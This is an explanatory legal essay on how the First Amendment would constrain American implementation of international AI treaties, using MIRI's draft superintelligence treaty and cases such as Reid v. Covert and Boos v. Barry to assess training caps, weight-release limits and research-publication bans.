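# First Amendment limits on treaties that restrict AI models and AI research

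## How treaties and the First Amendment work in American law

The First Amendment to the United States Constitution forbids the government to abridge the freedom of speech or of the press. Because it limits the laws Congress can pass, it also limits which international commitments the country can carry out. This affects several proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence, which would have countries cap the computing power used to build an AI model, stop developers from publishing finished models, and forbid scientists to publish some kinds of research. No American court has ruled on a treaty-based limit on AI. Lawyers therefore reason from the general rules on treaties and speech, and from decisions on other subjects, such as encryption software and state secrets.

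Most current AI models are neural networks, which turn an input such as a sentence into numbers and pass those numbers through many layers of arithmetic. The model's weights are the numbers by which each layer multiplies what it receives. A training program, not a person, sets the weights, adjusting them repeatedly to improve the network's outputs as it processes enormous amounts of data. Anyone with the weights, the architecture (the plan of the layers) and enough hardware can run the model. Many companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet, so they can turn a user away or withdraw the model. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download, run and modify the model. The developer cannot recall those copies, so a rule meant to keep weights out of circulation has to apply before publication. American courts are most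 suspicious of speech restrictions that apply at that stage.

### Three ways to make an international commitment

In American usage, a treaty is only one kind of international agreement. The President negotiates it, two thirds of the Senate must consent, and the President then ratifies it. The Senate can attach conditions to its consent, including reservations, which exclude or change the effect of a provision for the United States. In one example from *International Law and Agreements*, a Congressional Research Service guide for legislators (Mulligan 2023), the Senate consented to a treaty on food aid on the understanding that nothing in it required or authorized action that the Constitution prohibits.

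A congressional-executive agreement rests on an ordinary statute, which both houses pass before or after the negotiations. The North American Free Trade Agreement took this form. A sole executive agreement rests on the President's own constitutional powers. The 1973 agreement ending American participation in the Vietnam War was one. Presidents also make executive agreements under the authority of an earlier treaty. Mulligan cites estimates that executive agreements of all three kinds make up more than 90 percent of the country's international agreements.

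Scholars disagree about whether Congress can always approve an international agreement by statute instead of by a two-thirds vote of the Senate, and no court has held that the two methods are fully interchangeable. The law professor John Yoo has argued that arms control requires a treaty because it lies outside the powers that the Constitution lists for Congress, while trade agreements fall within those powers and can be approved by statute. An AI agreement could fit either category, because chips and software are articles of commerce but a cap on the most powerful models closely resembles arms control.

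All three forms rank below the Constitution, so the choice among them matters less for free speech than for a President's power to act alone. If the President's authority over a subject is unclear, courts look at whether Congress has approved, stayed silent or objected, and that authority is weakest when the President acts against Congress. Governments also sign nonbinding declarations, which can carry political weight but do not change American law.

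### Why a treaty alone would not make publication a crime

A treaty can bind the United States toward other countries without changing domestic law. In 2004 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had failed to tell 51 Mexican prisoners of their right to contact their consulate, and that it had to review their convictions and sentences. President George W. Bush directed state courts to comply. Texas would not reopen the case of one of the prisoners, José Medellín, who was on death row, and the Supreme Court ruled for the state in *Medellin v. Texas* (2008).

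Both sides in the case agreed that the country had an international obligation, but they disagreed about whether a Texas judge had to apply it. The Court defined a self-executing treaty as one that "has automatic domestic effect as federal law upon ratification," and the treaties in the case did not meet that definition. In the United Nations Charter, for instance, each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions. The Supreme Court read those words as a promise of future political action rather than an order to judges. The President could not turn that promise into domestic law with a memorandum, because that power belongs to Congress. Courts would probably read an AI treaty in which each party "undertakes to prohibit" certain research the same way.

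Even plainer wording might not be enough for a criminal ban. Two federal appeals courts, in *United States v. Postal* (1979) and *Hopson v. Kreps* (1980), said that treaty terms penalizing individuals need legislation before they take effect. The Supreme Court has not ruled directly on the point, as Mulligan notes, but the reasoning is old. The power to create crimes belongs to Congress, the House has no vote on treaties, and since 1812 federal courts have refused to punish conduct that no statute makes criminal.

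A treaty banning the publication of AI research would therefore commit the United States to the ban, and Congress would then pass an implementing statute that defines the forbidden publication, sets the penalty and names an agency to enforce it. A researcher facing prosecution would challenge that statute, and a court would review it as it would any other law about speech. If Congress never passed the statute, or a court struck it down, the United States could be in breach of the treaty while its citizens continued to publish lawfully. Alexander Hamilton and James Madison argued in 1796 over whether Congress has a duty to implement a treaty, and the question remains open. Congress can also override a treaty in American courts by passing a later statute.

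Sometimes an existing statute already gives the executive the power to carry out a treaty. For AI, the obvious candidate is export control law, which requires a government licence to send listed goods, software or technical information abroad or to foreign nationals. Relying on an existing statute avoids the wait for Congress to pass a new one, but the First Amendment still applies.

A treaty can expand Congress's power in one respect, by letting it legislate on matters otherwise left to the states. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court upheld a statute that implemented a treaty covering Canada by protecting migratory birds, although two lower courts had struck down similar pre-treaty statutes as an intrusion on the states. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), however, the justices refused to let an international agreement override individual rights.

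### Who has to obey the First Amendment, and what counts as speech

The First Amendment's text mentions only Congress, but courts apply it to the rest of the federal government and, through the Fourteenth Amendment, to the states. They do not apply it to private companies. A developer that judges its own model too dangerous to publish violates nobody's free-speech rights, and neither does a journal that rejects a paper. Companies could agree to withhold weights without raising a First Amendment question, though the agreement might break other laws. That changes if officials coerce them. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a regulator may not use threats against private firms to suppress speech that it could not suppress directly.

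A court first considers coverage, meaning whether the First Amendment applies to the restricted activity at all. It covers speaking, writing and printing, but not driving a truck. Other activities are harder to classify, and a legislature cannot settle the question by its choice of words. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the Supreme Court considered a Colorado law that forbade licensed counselors to practise conversion therapy on minors. Colorado defended the law as a regulation of treatment, but Kaley Chiles, the counselor who sued, only talked with her clients. The justices held, by eight votes to one, that the law regulated speech as applied to her. They looked at the law's effect in her case, even though it might reach electric shocks or drugs in others. By the same logic, a statute against "AI development activities" would regulate speech when the government used it against someone whose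 only act was to publish a paper.

It is much less clear whether the First Amendment protects model weights. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) argue that the amendment probably protects the training algorithms that engineers write and discuss, but not the weights. They liken weights to object code, the form of a program that a machine runs, rather than source code, the form that people write and read. On this view, weights are trillions of numbers that nobody reads, and they instruct a machine without carrying ideas between people. No court has ruled on this argument.

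Arguing that an AI model is not a person does not help the government much, because people speak through models and read their output, and the Supreme Court has long recognized a right to receive information. In *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) agrees that a model has no more free-speech rights than a toaster, but concludes that ordinary free-speech rules govern restrictions on AI wherever human speakers or readers are involved.

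### Content, conduct and the level of scrutiny

If the First Amendment covers the activity, courts next ask whether the rule is content-based or content-neutral. A content-based rule depends on what someone says, as a law against discussing fishing online would. Such laws are presumptively unconstitutional and usually face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to prove that the restriction is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. Few laws pass this test. Laws that favour one opinion over another on the same subject are even less likely to survive. Colorado's law had this problem because it let counselors support a client's gender transition but not try to talk the client out of it. There are exceptions for old categories such as fraud and defamation, but the Supreme Court stressed in *Chiles* that these are few and narrow.

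A ban on publishing certain AI research would restrict speech by subject matter rather than opinion, and *Chiles* may leave a little room for such a ban. Justice Elena Kagan's separate opinion, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, suggests that a content-based law that takes no side might face a different level of scrutiny, according to *The Counselor Will See You Now*, a student law review's commentary on the case. The two justices' view is not a holding.

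A content-neutral rule is one the government can justify without regard to what anyone says, such as a ban on noisy parades at night. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to these rules. The rule must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, must not burden much more speech than necessary, and must leave people other good ways to communicate their message. Governments often win under this test, so it matters a great deal whether a rule is classified as content-neutral. Sunstein puts a flat ban on certain kinds of AI, and a general pause, in this category, but he does so quickly, and some bans may not fit. If a law singled out models by the information they can supply, such as instructions for growing a pathogen, challengers could argue that it is based on content.

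A related test covers laws aimed at conduct that happen to catch someone making a point. It comes from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which David O'Brien burned his draft card to protest the Vietnam War and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction. Under *O'Brien* a law of this kind stands if it meets four conditions:

- the subject lies within the government's constitutional power;
- the law furthers an important or substantial interest;
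- that interest has nothing to do with suppressing expression;
- the incidental limit on speech is no greater than the interest requires.

The government said it needed intact draft cards to run the draft, regardless of what a person meant by burning one. Texas had no comparable reason to punish a man for burning an American flag. It lost *Texas v. Johnson* (1989) because its interest in the flag concerned the message that burning it sent. Under later decisions, a law can meet the fourth condition even if a less restrictive method is available, as long as it achieves the government's purpose better than the government could without it.

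### Prior restraints and licences

A prior restraint is an order or licence requirement that stops speech before it happens, rather than punishing it afterwards. In a 1973 decision that Sunstein quotes, the Supreme Court said the particular danger of a prior restraint is that it suppresses a communication before anyone has properly determined that the law may forbid it. The speaker has to stay silent while the case is argued, instead of publishing and then defending the choice in court. Courts therefore presume prior restraints invalid. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government could not overcome that presumption even to stop newspapers from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War.

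Mark and Scher separate outright prohibitions on publication, which they call classic prior restraints, from administrative ones, in which an agency must approve something before release. Licences of the second sort can survive, but the agency has to follow a strict procedure. The leading case is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, showed a film without first submitting it to the state's censorship board, and Maryland convicted him although it conceded that the board would have approved the film. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. A state could ask to see films in advance, the justices held, but only under these safeguards:

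- the censor carries the burden of proving that the film is unprotected;
- within a short, fixed time the censor must either grant the licence or go to court;
- the court must reach a final decision promptly.

Other permit cases also require clear standards for granting a licence. In *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham* (1969), the Court reversed the conviction of a civil-rights leader who had marched without a permit, because the city's ordinance let officials refuse one on grounds as vague as "morals" or "decency."

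The full *Freedman* procedure does not apply to every permit. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), a case about rallies in city parks, the Court held that a content-neutral permit scheme needs only adequate standards and effective review by a court. Chicago's scheme was content-neutral because it regulated the use of the parks, unlike Maryland's board in *Freedman*, which judged what was in the films.

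## A draft treaty to halt superintelligence and the three kinds of limit in it

The most detailed proposal for an AI treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to do so safely. The first version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) revised the text and recast it as an agreement led by the United States and China. Aaron Scher also co-wrote *Governing AI R&D*, the legal paper on AI and the First Amendment. No government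 has adopted either version, and the drafters concede that the political will does not yet exist.

### Training limits and existing models

Both versions measure a training run in floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that a computer performs on numbers with fractional parts. They ban any run above 10^24 operations and any post-training, which is further training of a finished model, above 10^23. Developers must report a run between 10^22 and 10^24 in advance and get approval for it. Below 10^22 they may train freely.

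A run at the upper limit would cost around a million dollars, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. That is small by industry standards. Two open-weight models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, took about four and five times as much computation, respectively. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. Anyone with a larger cluster would have to keep it in a declared facility, where inspectors could check what the chips were doing.

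The drafters would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can measure that before training it. They admit that nobody knows how many operations it would take to train a superintelligence. They chose a low limit partly because algorithms keep improving. By one estimate they cite, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run at the limit four years from now could produce a model that would take about 80 times as much computation to train today.

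People could keep using models trained before the agreement, including those above the limit. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 such models in mid-2025. Developers had already published the weights of many of them, so the drafters thought it infeasible to stop people from running them and chose instead to limit large modifications.

### Restricted research, and what each country must do about it

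A cap on computation would become less effective as algorithms improved, so the draft also restricts research. An international body would classify restricted research as controlled or banned. Controlled research could continue under monitoring and would be open to the body's review. Each country would have to prevent banned research "by any entity within its jurisdiction." Both versions cover better training methods, ways of spreading training over scattered computers, and advances in AI chips, but they differ in scope and several other respects.

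| | Web version | November 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Governing council | 15 countries, mostly deciding by majority | The United States and China at first, deciding by consensus |
| Approval of runs between 10^22 and 10^24 | Silence for 30 days counts as approval, but the agency can extend the period without limit | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing |
| Methods allowed in those runs | No approved list | Only techniques on an approved list |
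| Restricted AI methods | Any improvement in the capability or efficiency of frontier models, and any research into AI beyond machine learning | Improvements that "significantly" raise capability toward superintelligence or "dramatically" cut the computation needed |
| Possible monitoring of past researchers | Employment and whereabouts | Employment |

The later text is narrower, and it expressly permits work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis. It is also vaguer, because a researcher has to guess what counts as a dramatic saving. In both versions, the body's director could change the boundaries immediately in an emergency, and the change could stand for thirty days before the council had to approve it.

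Each country would create or empower an agency to keep in touch with researchers who work on topics close to the restricted ones, punish violations severely enough to deter them, and give anyone who accidentally makes a forbidden discovery a secure way to report it. The draft leaves the penalties to national legislatures.

Under one paragraph of the draft treaty, a country must not "assist, encourage, or share" banned research, including by teaching or publishing. Read literally, this paragraph binds governments, and the American government can decline to publish or fund research without censoring anyone. But the duty to prevent banned research also covers private people, and the drafters suggest in their notes that domestic enforcement could start with publication and funding. If Congress followed that suggestion, it would restrict what scientists may say.

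The annotations cover this problem only briefly. A footnote in both versions mentions *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), a dispute over an article about the hydrogen bomb, and notes that the Supreme Court might have ruled on the "born secret" doctrine if the government had not dropped the case. Under that doctrine, certain nuclear information is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, creates it. Scher and colleagues call its application to private work "a matter of unresolved constitutionality," but still offer the doctrine as a model for AI. Neither version makes an exception for constitutional rights.

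### Sorting the limits

For First Amendment purposes, these provisions and their relatives in other proposals fall into three groups:

- **Limits on training** control how much computation a developer may use to make a model.
- **Limits on releasing weights** control whether a developer may hand a finished model to the public.
- **Limits on research and its publication** control what scientists may investigate, and what they may tell others.

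MIRI's draft sets strong limits on training and research but has no separate rule on releasing weights. It forbids countries from deploying superintelligence, and it is designed to prevent dangerous models from existing rather than to regulate their distribution. Licensing proposals do cover release. Mark and Scher discuss one in which an agency would have to approve training, publication of the weights and paid access over the internet.

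Other proposals from 2026 are less specific. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) proposes that the United States prohibit the development of superintelligence at home and then negotiate an international ban, enforced through chip supply and data-centre monitoring. Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, sets no numerical cap and proposes no ban on publishing. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, called in July 2026 for a verified slowdown by the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look*, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the proposal's six authors, wants companies to be open about "everything but the model weights." That would keep weights secret but make more research public, whereas MIRI would suppress some research.

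### The argument that a training cap regulates conduct

A government defending the cap would probably begin with *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986). A sheriff's deputy in New York State had seen customers soliciting prostitution in an adult bookstore, and the county sought to close the premises for a year under a public-health law. The owners argued that because the First Amendment protects selling books, the closure had to pass the *O'Brien* test for laws that incidentally limit expression. New York's highest court agreed, but the Supreme Court did not. The majority reasoned that prostitution expresses nothing and that selling books in the same building does not exempt a business from a general law. The First Amendment therefore did not apply, and the closure did not have to pass the *O'Brien* test.

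On this view, a cap on computation resembles a limit on engine size, because an inspector counts the same operations whether the model will write sonnets, steer a truck or design enzymes. A training run is also not much like a protest, since chips adjusting numbers in a locked building have no audience. AEI's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs* describes the usual test for expressive conduct, from *Spence v. Washington* (1974), which requires that the act convey a particular message and that an audience be likely to understand it.

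The training code is a harder case, because engineers do write and read it. But protection for a plan does not always extend to carrying it out. Mark and Scher compare a model to a skyscraper, whose drawings communicate ideas among architects and builders, but whose working parts get no First Amendment protection. They also cite *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000), in which a federal appeals court declined to treat trading software as speech. Customers were supposed to follow the software's buy and sell signals mechanically, without using judgment, and a chip executes a training program even more mechanically.

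### The argument that a training cap regulates speech

Developers would answer with *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). Vermont had restricted the sale and use of pharmacy records showing which doctors prescribed which drugs. Drug companies could not use the records for marketing, but others could use them for purposes such as research. Vermont argued that it was regulating access to a commodity. The Supreme Court struck the law down, observing that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech." Developers would argue that model weights are information and that training creates them.

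They would add that the government cannot get around the First Amendment by restricting the tools of speech. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that publications used, because it singled out the press and then a few large papers within it. Minnesota exempted the first $100,000 worth each year, so only a handful of newspapers paid, and the Star Tribune alone paid about two thirds of the total. The Court ruled this way even though the tax did not depend on what anyone printed and there was no sign that the legislature meant to punish the press. In *Sorrell*, the Court drew on that case when it compared Vermont's law to one that barred trade magazines from buying ink.

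The draft treaty is similar. It limits computation, which a language model needs as a newspaper needs ink, exempts small users, and places the burden on a limited number of developers. *Does the First Amendment Confer a ‘Right to Compute’?*, an opinion article in Scientific American, makes a version of this argument. It concedes that steering a driverless car is purely functional, but says that generative models commonly produce writing, images and music, so a cap on computation could do more than incidental harm to expression.

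How much this matters depends partly on whether a model's output is speech, which is disputed. One of the first judges to face the question doubted that "words strung together by an LLM are speech." TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that this view is contrary to law and logic. Salib (2024) holds that AI outputs are not protected speech, and that rules on them should be treated like rules in less protected areas, such as the regulation of loudspeakers. Even if Salib is wrong about outputs, a rule on building a model is further removed from speech than a rule on what the model produces.

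### Which argument fits a cap measured in operations

The conduct argument fits better, though *Arcara* probably doesn't fully support it. The prostitution in that case had nothing to do with selling books, whereas training is how a developer makes a product whose main function may be to write. *Arcara* also left room for First Amendment review where a law aimed at non-expressive activity inevitably singles out people engaged in expression. A cautious court might therefore assume the amendment applies and use intermediate scrutiny under *O'Brien*.

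*Sorrell* supports developers less than its most quoted line suggests. The majority relied on the fact that Vermont's law discriminated by speaker and by the purpose of the speech, whereas a cap of 10^24 operations applies to every developer and every subject. The majority did not decide whether the records were themselves speech, and it confirmed that laws directed at commerce or conduct may impose incidental burdens on speech.

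*Minneapolis Star* is the more serious obstacle, since the cap treats AI training differently from other heavy computing, such as weather simulation. But the Court said in that case that a special characteristic of the press could justify special treatment, and Minnesota had pointed to none. It wanted revenue, which it could have raised by taxing businesses generally. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), the Court applied only intermediate scrutiny to rules that singled out cable companies, because those companies had an unusual power to cut off broadcasters. A government could defend an AI cap in a similar way if it could show that large training runs are unusually dangerous.

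The cap would then have a good chance of surviving. Preventing a catastrophe is an important interest unrelated to anyone's message, and people could still write, publish and use existing models. The weak point would be how low the threshold is. Four justices wrote in *Turner* that the government must show that the harms it fears are real and not merely conjectural, and when the case returned in 1997, the Court deferred to Congress's predictions because substantial evidence supported them. MIRI's threshold is low enough to cover models that its own staff do not yet consider dangerous, and it would stop universities and small companies as well as the leading laboratories. Challengers could argue that the cap burdens much more speech than necessary. Congress would need a record on algorithmic progress to explain why the limit had to be so low.

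Mark and Scher are more worried. They write that if the First Amendment protects AI, outright bans on development "riskily stray toward classic prior restraints," and they think a licensing system would be safer. Their concern is strongest if a court regards training itself as speech. Otherwise the comparison to prior restraints is strained, because a developer who obeys a cap can still say anything.

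Parts of the draft would be harder to defend than its numerical cap. Exemptions for medical technology and self-driving vehicles make sense as policy, but the cap becomes less neutral the more officials pick among subjects. The draft also lets the international body halt an approved run if monitoring shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors." That standard is about as loose as "morals" and "decency" in Birmingham's parade ordinance, and an official who used it to stop a run because of a model's answers about politics would be judging content.

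The process for approving mid-sized runs also has gaps. The web version allows unlimited extensions and permits appeals only to the body's own director or council. In the later version, an American or a Chinese inspector could refuse a run, with no stated deadline and no judicial review. If the First Amendment applies, the implementing statute would have to add adequate standards and judicial review.

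Developers seeking approval must also hand over their training code, and in the later version their training data. That raises a compelled-speech question that a pending case may help answer. xAI sued to block AB 2013, a California law that requires AI developers to disclose information about their training data. A federal judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026 but, according to the research institute LawAI, saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on the First Amendment. xAI's appeal is before the Ninth Circuit. A confidential report to an inspector should be easier to justify than public disclosure, but officials would still have to explain why they needed all the code.

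### Banning an experiment and banning a paper about it

Suppose a researcher invents a training method that halves the computation a language model needs. Testing it in a run of 10^25 operations would break the training cap. Testing it for a day on eight chips would fall far below even the reporting threshold, but the web version would still restrict that research because the method improves efficiency. Writing a paper about the method would take almost no computation.

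Large training runs are the easiest of the three to forbid, because scientists have no general exemption from laws about dangerous acts and the Supreme Court has never recognized a First Amendment right to perform an experiment. In *Zemel v. Rusk* (1965), the Court rejected a traveller's claim that a ban on visiting Cuba violated the right to gather information. It pointed out that almost any restriction on action reduces the flow of information. Its example was that keeping people out of the White House makes it harder for them to learn how the country is run, but doesn't give them a constitutional right to enter.

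Researchers can reply by citing *ACLU v. Alvarez* (2012), in which a federal appeals court protected people who wanted to record police officers in public. The court reasoned that the right to publish a recording would mean little if the state could forbid anyone to make it. Researchers could likewise argue that the right to publish results would mean little if the state could forbid the experiments that produce them. But the case gives them only limited help, because most experiments, unlike recordings, are not themselves a means of communication.

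The eight-chip test raises a First Amendment problem because it depends on what the researcher is trying to find out. Running the chips is not hazardous in itself, and the same chips could lawfully run all day on another problem. Scher and colleagues want to stop algorithmic progress because better methods could let people build dangerous systems with fewer chips, and the government would struggle to call that interest unrelated to the spread of ideas. Much of the research also consists of doing mathematics, writing code and talking to colleagues. After *Chiles v. Salazar*, someone who had only worked out an algorithm on a whiteboard and explained it to a class would have a strong argument that this was speech.

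A statute could avoid some of this by defining the forbidden experiment as a physical operation, such as coordinating scattered chips to train a model above the cap. That definition would cover fewer of the discoveries MIRI fears. It would also leave the researcher free to write the paper, and a ban on publishing the paper would face the much heavier presumption against prior restraints.

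## Reid v. Covert and Boos v. Barry: treaties cannot override free speech

A government defending a ban on AI publications could argue that a promise to other countries deserves more weight than an ordinary policy of Congress. The Supreme Court considered a similar argument in two murder cases from the 1950s. Clarice Covert killed her husband, an Air Force sergeant, at an American airbase in England. Dorothy Smith killed hers, an Army officer, at a post in Japan. Both women were civilians, but the military's criminal code also applied to civilians "accompanying" the armed forces abroad. Courts-martial tried both women without a jury and sentenced them to life in prison, despite considerable evidence that Smith was insane. A military appeals court reversed Covert's conviction because of errors concerning her insanity defence. She was awaiting a second court-martial when her lawyer asked a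 civilian judge to release her. Smith's father filed a similar petition for his daughter.

The Constitution guarantees a jury in federal criminal trials. To justify trying the women without one, the government relied partly on its agreements with the two host countries. Under a 1942 executive agreement, Britain left crimes by American service members and their dependents to American military courts, and the United States promised that those courts would be willing and able to punish the offenders. The agreement with Japan was the same in all important respects. The government argued that trying the women by court-martial was a necessary and proper way to keep these promises.

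In June 1956, less than six weeks after hearing the cases, five justices upheld the trials, relying on old decisions that had allowed trials without juries overseas. The Court then took the unusual step of rehearing the cases. By the time it ruled again, two justices from the majority had retired and a third, John Marshall Harlan, had changed his mind. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the women won by six votes to two. In its teaching notes, Oxford University Press attributes the reversal to these changes.

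### Justice Black's argument

Justice Hugo Black wrote the lead opinion in Reid v. Covert. The government's best textual argument came from the Supremacy Clause, which lists the kinds of law that bind every judge in the country. Federal statutes must be made "in Pursuance" of the Constitution, but treaties need only be made "under the Authority of the United States." A literal reading might mean that a properly ratified treaty is supreme even if it contradicts the Constitution.

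Black attributed the difference to the framers' wish to preserve agreements made before the Constitution, including the peace treaties that ended the Revolutionary War. The country could not have made those treaties in pursuance of a Constitution that did not yet exist. He found nothing in the drafting and ratification debates to suggest that the framers also meant to free later treaties from constitutional limits.

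Justice Black added two arguments from the structure of the Constitution. An amendment normally needs two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states. If a treaty could override the Bill of Rights, the President and two thirds of the Senate could in effect amend the Constitution by themselves. Black also pointed out that a later statute overrides an earlier treaty in American courts. Since that statute must itself obey the Constitution, it would make little sense for the treaty to override the Constitution.

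*Missouri v. Holland*, the migratory bird case, was harder to fit with this view because a treaty had apparently let Congress do something it otherwise could not. Black replied that the bird treaty did not conflict with any specific constitutional prohibition. The objection to it rested on the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states or the people the powers that the Constitution does not give the national government. Because the Constitution gives the national government the power to make treaties, a valid treaty does not take away any power the amendment reserves.

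The First Amendment works differently, since it forbids certain uses of powers the government does have. An AI treaty might help Congress regulate a small computer cluster that would otherwise be a matter for the states, but it would not help Congress stop the cluster's owner from publishing an article.

Black also wrote that if it became impossible to carry out the country's foreign commitments within constitutional limits, the Constitution should be amended. He noted that the states had taken less than two years, on average, to ratify each amendment. That is still slow for people who want an AI treaty urgently, and no amendment has ever narrowed the First Amendment.

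### How four votes became settled law

Only three other justices joined Black's opinion, which contains the sentence that lawyers now quote most often from *Reid*, that "no agreement with a foreign nation can confer power" free from constitutional restraints. Harlan and Felix Frankfurter agreed with the result on narrower grounds, and neither adopted Black's discussion of treaties. The 1957 majority therefore agreed only that the military could not try civilian dependents for capital crimes in peacetime. Harlan thought that courts-martial might still be acceptable for lesser offences. Justice Tom Clark complained in dissent that the Court had produced three opinions and no guidance, and wrote that the cases did not concern the relationship between treaties and the Constitution.

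Courts and commentators nonetheless treat the principle as settled, with good reason. The majority divided over how far jury rights protect Americans overseas, but none of the justices argued that a treaty could take away a right that would otherwise apply. An AI researcher publishing from California would not have to show that the First Amendment reaches abroad. Black's principle was also older than his opinion. In *Geofroy v. Riggs* (1890), the Court had said that the treaty power does not extend "so far as to authorize what the Constitution forbids." The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, cites *Reid* in its constitutional commentary for the rule that a treaty cannot override a specific constitutional guarantee. Most importantly, in a 1988 free speech case, five justices quoted Black's sentence and called it "well established."

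### Critical signs outside embassies

In 1938 Congress made it illegal to display, within 500 feet of a foreign embassy in Washington, any sign that tended to bring the foreign government into "public odium" or "public disrepute." Signs praising the government remained legal. A second clause made it illegal for three or more people to gather within the same distance and refuse a police order to disperse. In *Boos v. Barry* (1988), three would-be protesters challenged both clauses. Michael Boos and Bridget Brooker wanted to stand outside the Soviet embassy with signs reading "Release Sakharov," after the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov, and "Solidarity." Michael Waller wanted to carry a sign reading "Stop the killing" near the Nicaraguan embassy.

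The city and the federal government defended the law as a way to meet obligations under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations. Article 22 gives a host country a "special duty" to protect embassies and to prevent any disturbance of their peace or "impairment of [their] dignity." The federal appeals court had accepted this defence and upheld the ban on signs even under strict scrutiny. According to a US Department of Justice brief, that court's long historical analysis ended with Article 22.

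The Supreme Court struck down the ban on signs by five votes to three. It first had to decide whether the ban was content-based. The government argued that it was not, because foreign governments' policies, rather than any American official's opinions, determined which signs were critical. It also argued that the law was really aimed at a secondary effect of the signs, the country's failure to meet its international obligation.

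Justice Sandra Day O'Connor rejected both arguments. The law banned an entire category of speech, and the harm to a diplomat's dignity came directly from reading the message. Only two colleagues joined this part of her opinion in full, but two more agreed that the ban was content-based. Her reasoning would make it difficult to defend a ban on papers about efficient training methods as a neutral way to carry out a treaty, because officials would have to read a paper to know whether it was illegal, and the harm they feared would come from what readers might learn from it.

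The ban on signs therefore faced strict scrutiny. The Court accepted that the United States has a "vital national interest" in complying with international law. It also recognized that protecting foreign diplomats makes other countries more likely to protect American ones. But O'Connor wrote that an interest does not automatically become compelling under the First Amendment because international law recognizes it. The Court left open whether international law could ever require some adjustment to the usual analysis.

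The justices could leave that question open because the law was not narrowly tailored, even if protecting diplomats' dignity was a compelling interest. Everywhere else in the country, Congress relied on a milder statute that punished people for intimidating, threatening or harassing foreign officials, or for obstructing their work. Congress had adopted that statute to meet the country's international obligations. The 1972 version had also restricted some picketing, but Congress repealed that part in 1976 because of concerns about free speech. By the time the Supreme Court ruled, Congress had asked the District of Columbia to reconsider the 1938 law, and the District had voted for a repeal that would take effect once Congress extended the milder statute to Washington.

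Officials replied that Washington needed a stricter law because it had more embassies. The Court noted that New York reportedly had more foreign missions, and that the number was irrelevant because an embassy's dignity needs the same protection however many others are in the city. If the milder statute satisfied the treaty elsewhere, it should be enough in Washington.

All eight participating justices upheld the other clause, on gatherings, but only because the appeals court had interpreted it narrowly. Under that interpretation, police could disperse a group only if its activity was directed at an embassy and they reasonably believed it threatened the embassy's security or peace. Both clauses served the same treaty, but one depended on whether speech was critical and the other on a threat of disruption. A court might similarly split laws implementing an AI treaty, upholding a statute against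 training runs above a certain size but striking down a ban on writing about them.

*Boos* is an imperfect guide to such a treaty. The diplomatic convention requires "all appropriate steps," which leaves each country some choice of method. A treaty that required parties to prohibit the publication of certain research would leave Congress less room to choose a milder measure. The danger would also be more serious than offense to a diplomat. These differences matter if the government argues that the treaty itself gives it a compelling interest.

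### Can a treaty supply the compelling interest?

The government would argue that keeping its treaty commitments is itself a compelling interest, particularly if breaking them might lead other countries to abandon the agreement. This argument accepts that a treaty cannot remove a constitutional right.

The Supreme Court considered a similar argument in a case about a hallucinogenic tea called hoasca. The União do Vegetal, a religious group with roots in Brazil and about 130 American members, drinks the tea as a sacrament. Hoasca contains DMT, which is illegal under the Controlled Substances Act. The group sued under the Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993, which requires the government to meet a compelling-interest test when it substantially burdens someone's religious practice.

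The government invoked the 1971 United Nations Convention on Psychotropic Substances, which requires the United States to prohibit DMT. The question the Supreme Court agreed to decide expressly mentioned the treaty violation. According to Opinio Juris' *Charming Betsy and Psychedelic Tea* (2005), the government's brief presented the international obligation as the compelling interest.

A lower court had avoided the problem by finding that the convention did not cover the tea. In *Gonzales v. O Centro Espirita Beneficente Uniao do Vegetal* (2006), the Supreme Court held that the convention did cover the tea, because it was a mixture containing DMT, but still ruled against the government. The government's only evidence on the treaty was two statements from State Department officials about the general importance of honouring international obligations and leading the fight against drugs. The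 Court did not doubt the importance of either, but said that such general interests were not enough "standing alone," and the government had offered no evidence about the international consequences of letting this group drink this tea.

The ruling interpreted a statute, not the First Amendment, but the Court's reasoning carries over well to free speech. The Court said judges should apply the statute's test just as they apply the constitutional one, and it relied on *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), which had kept a law restricting online speech on hold. In both cases the government had to prove its justification even at the preliminary stage, when a judge decides whether to suspend enforcement. The evidence on the tea's health risks and its possible diversion to other users was evenly balanced, so the government lost.

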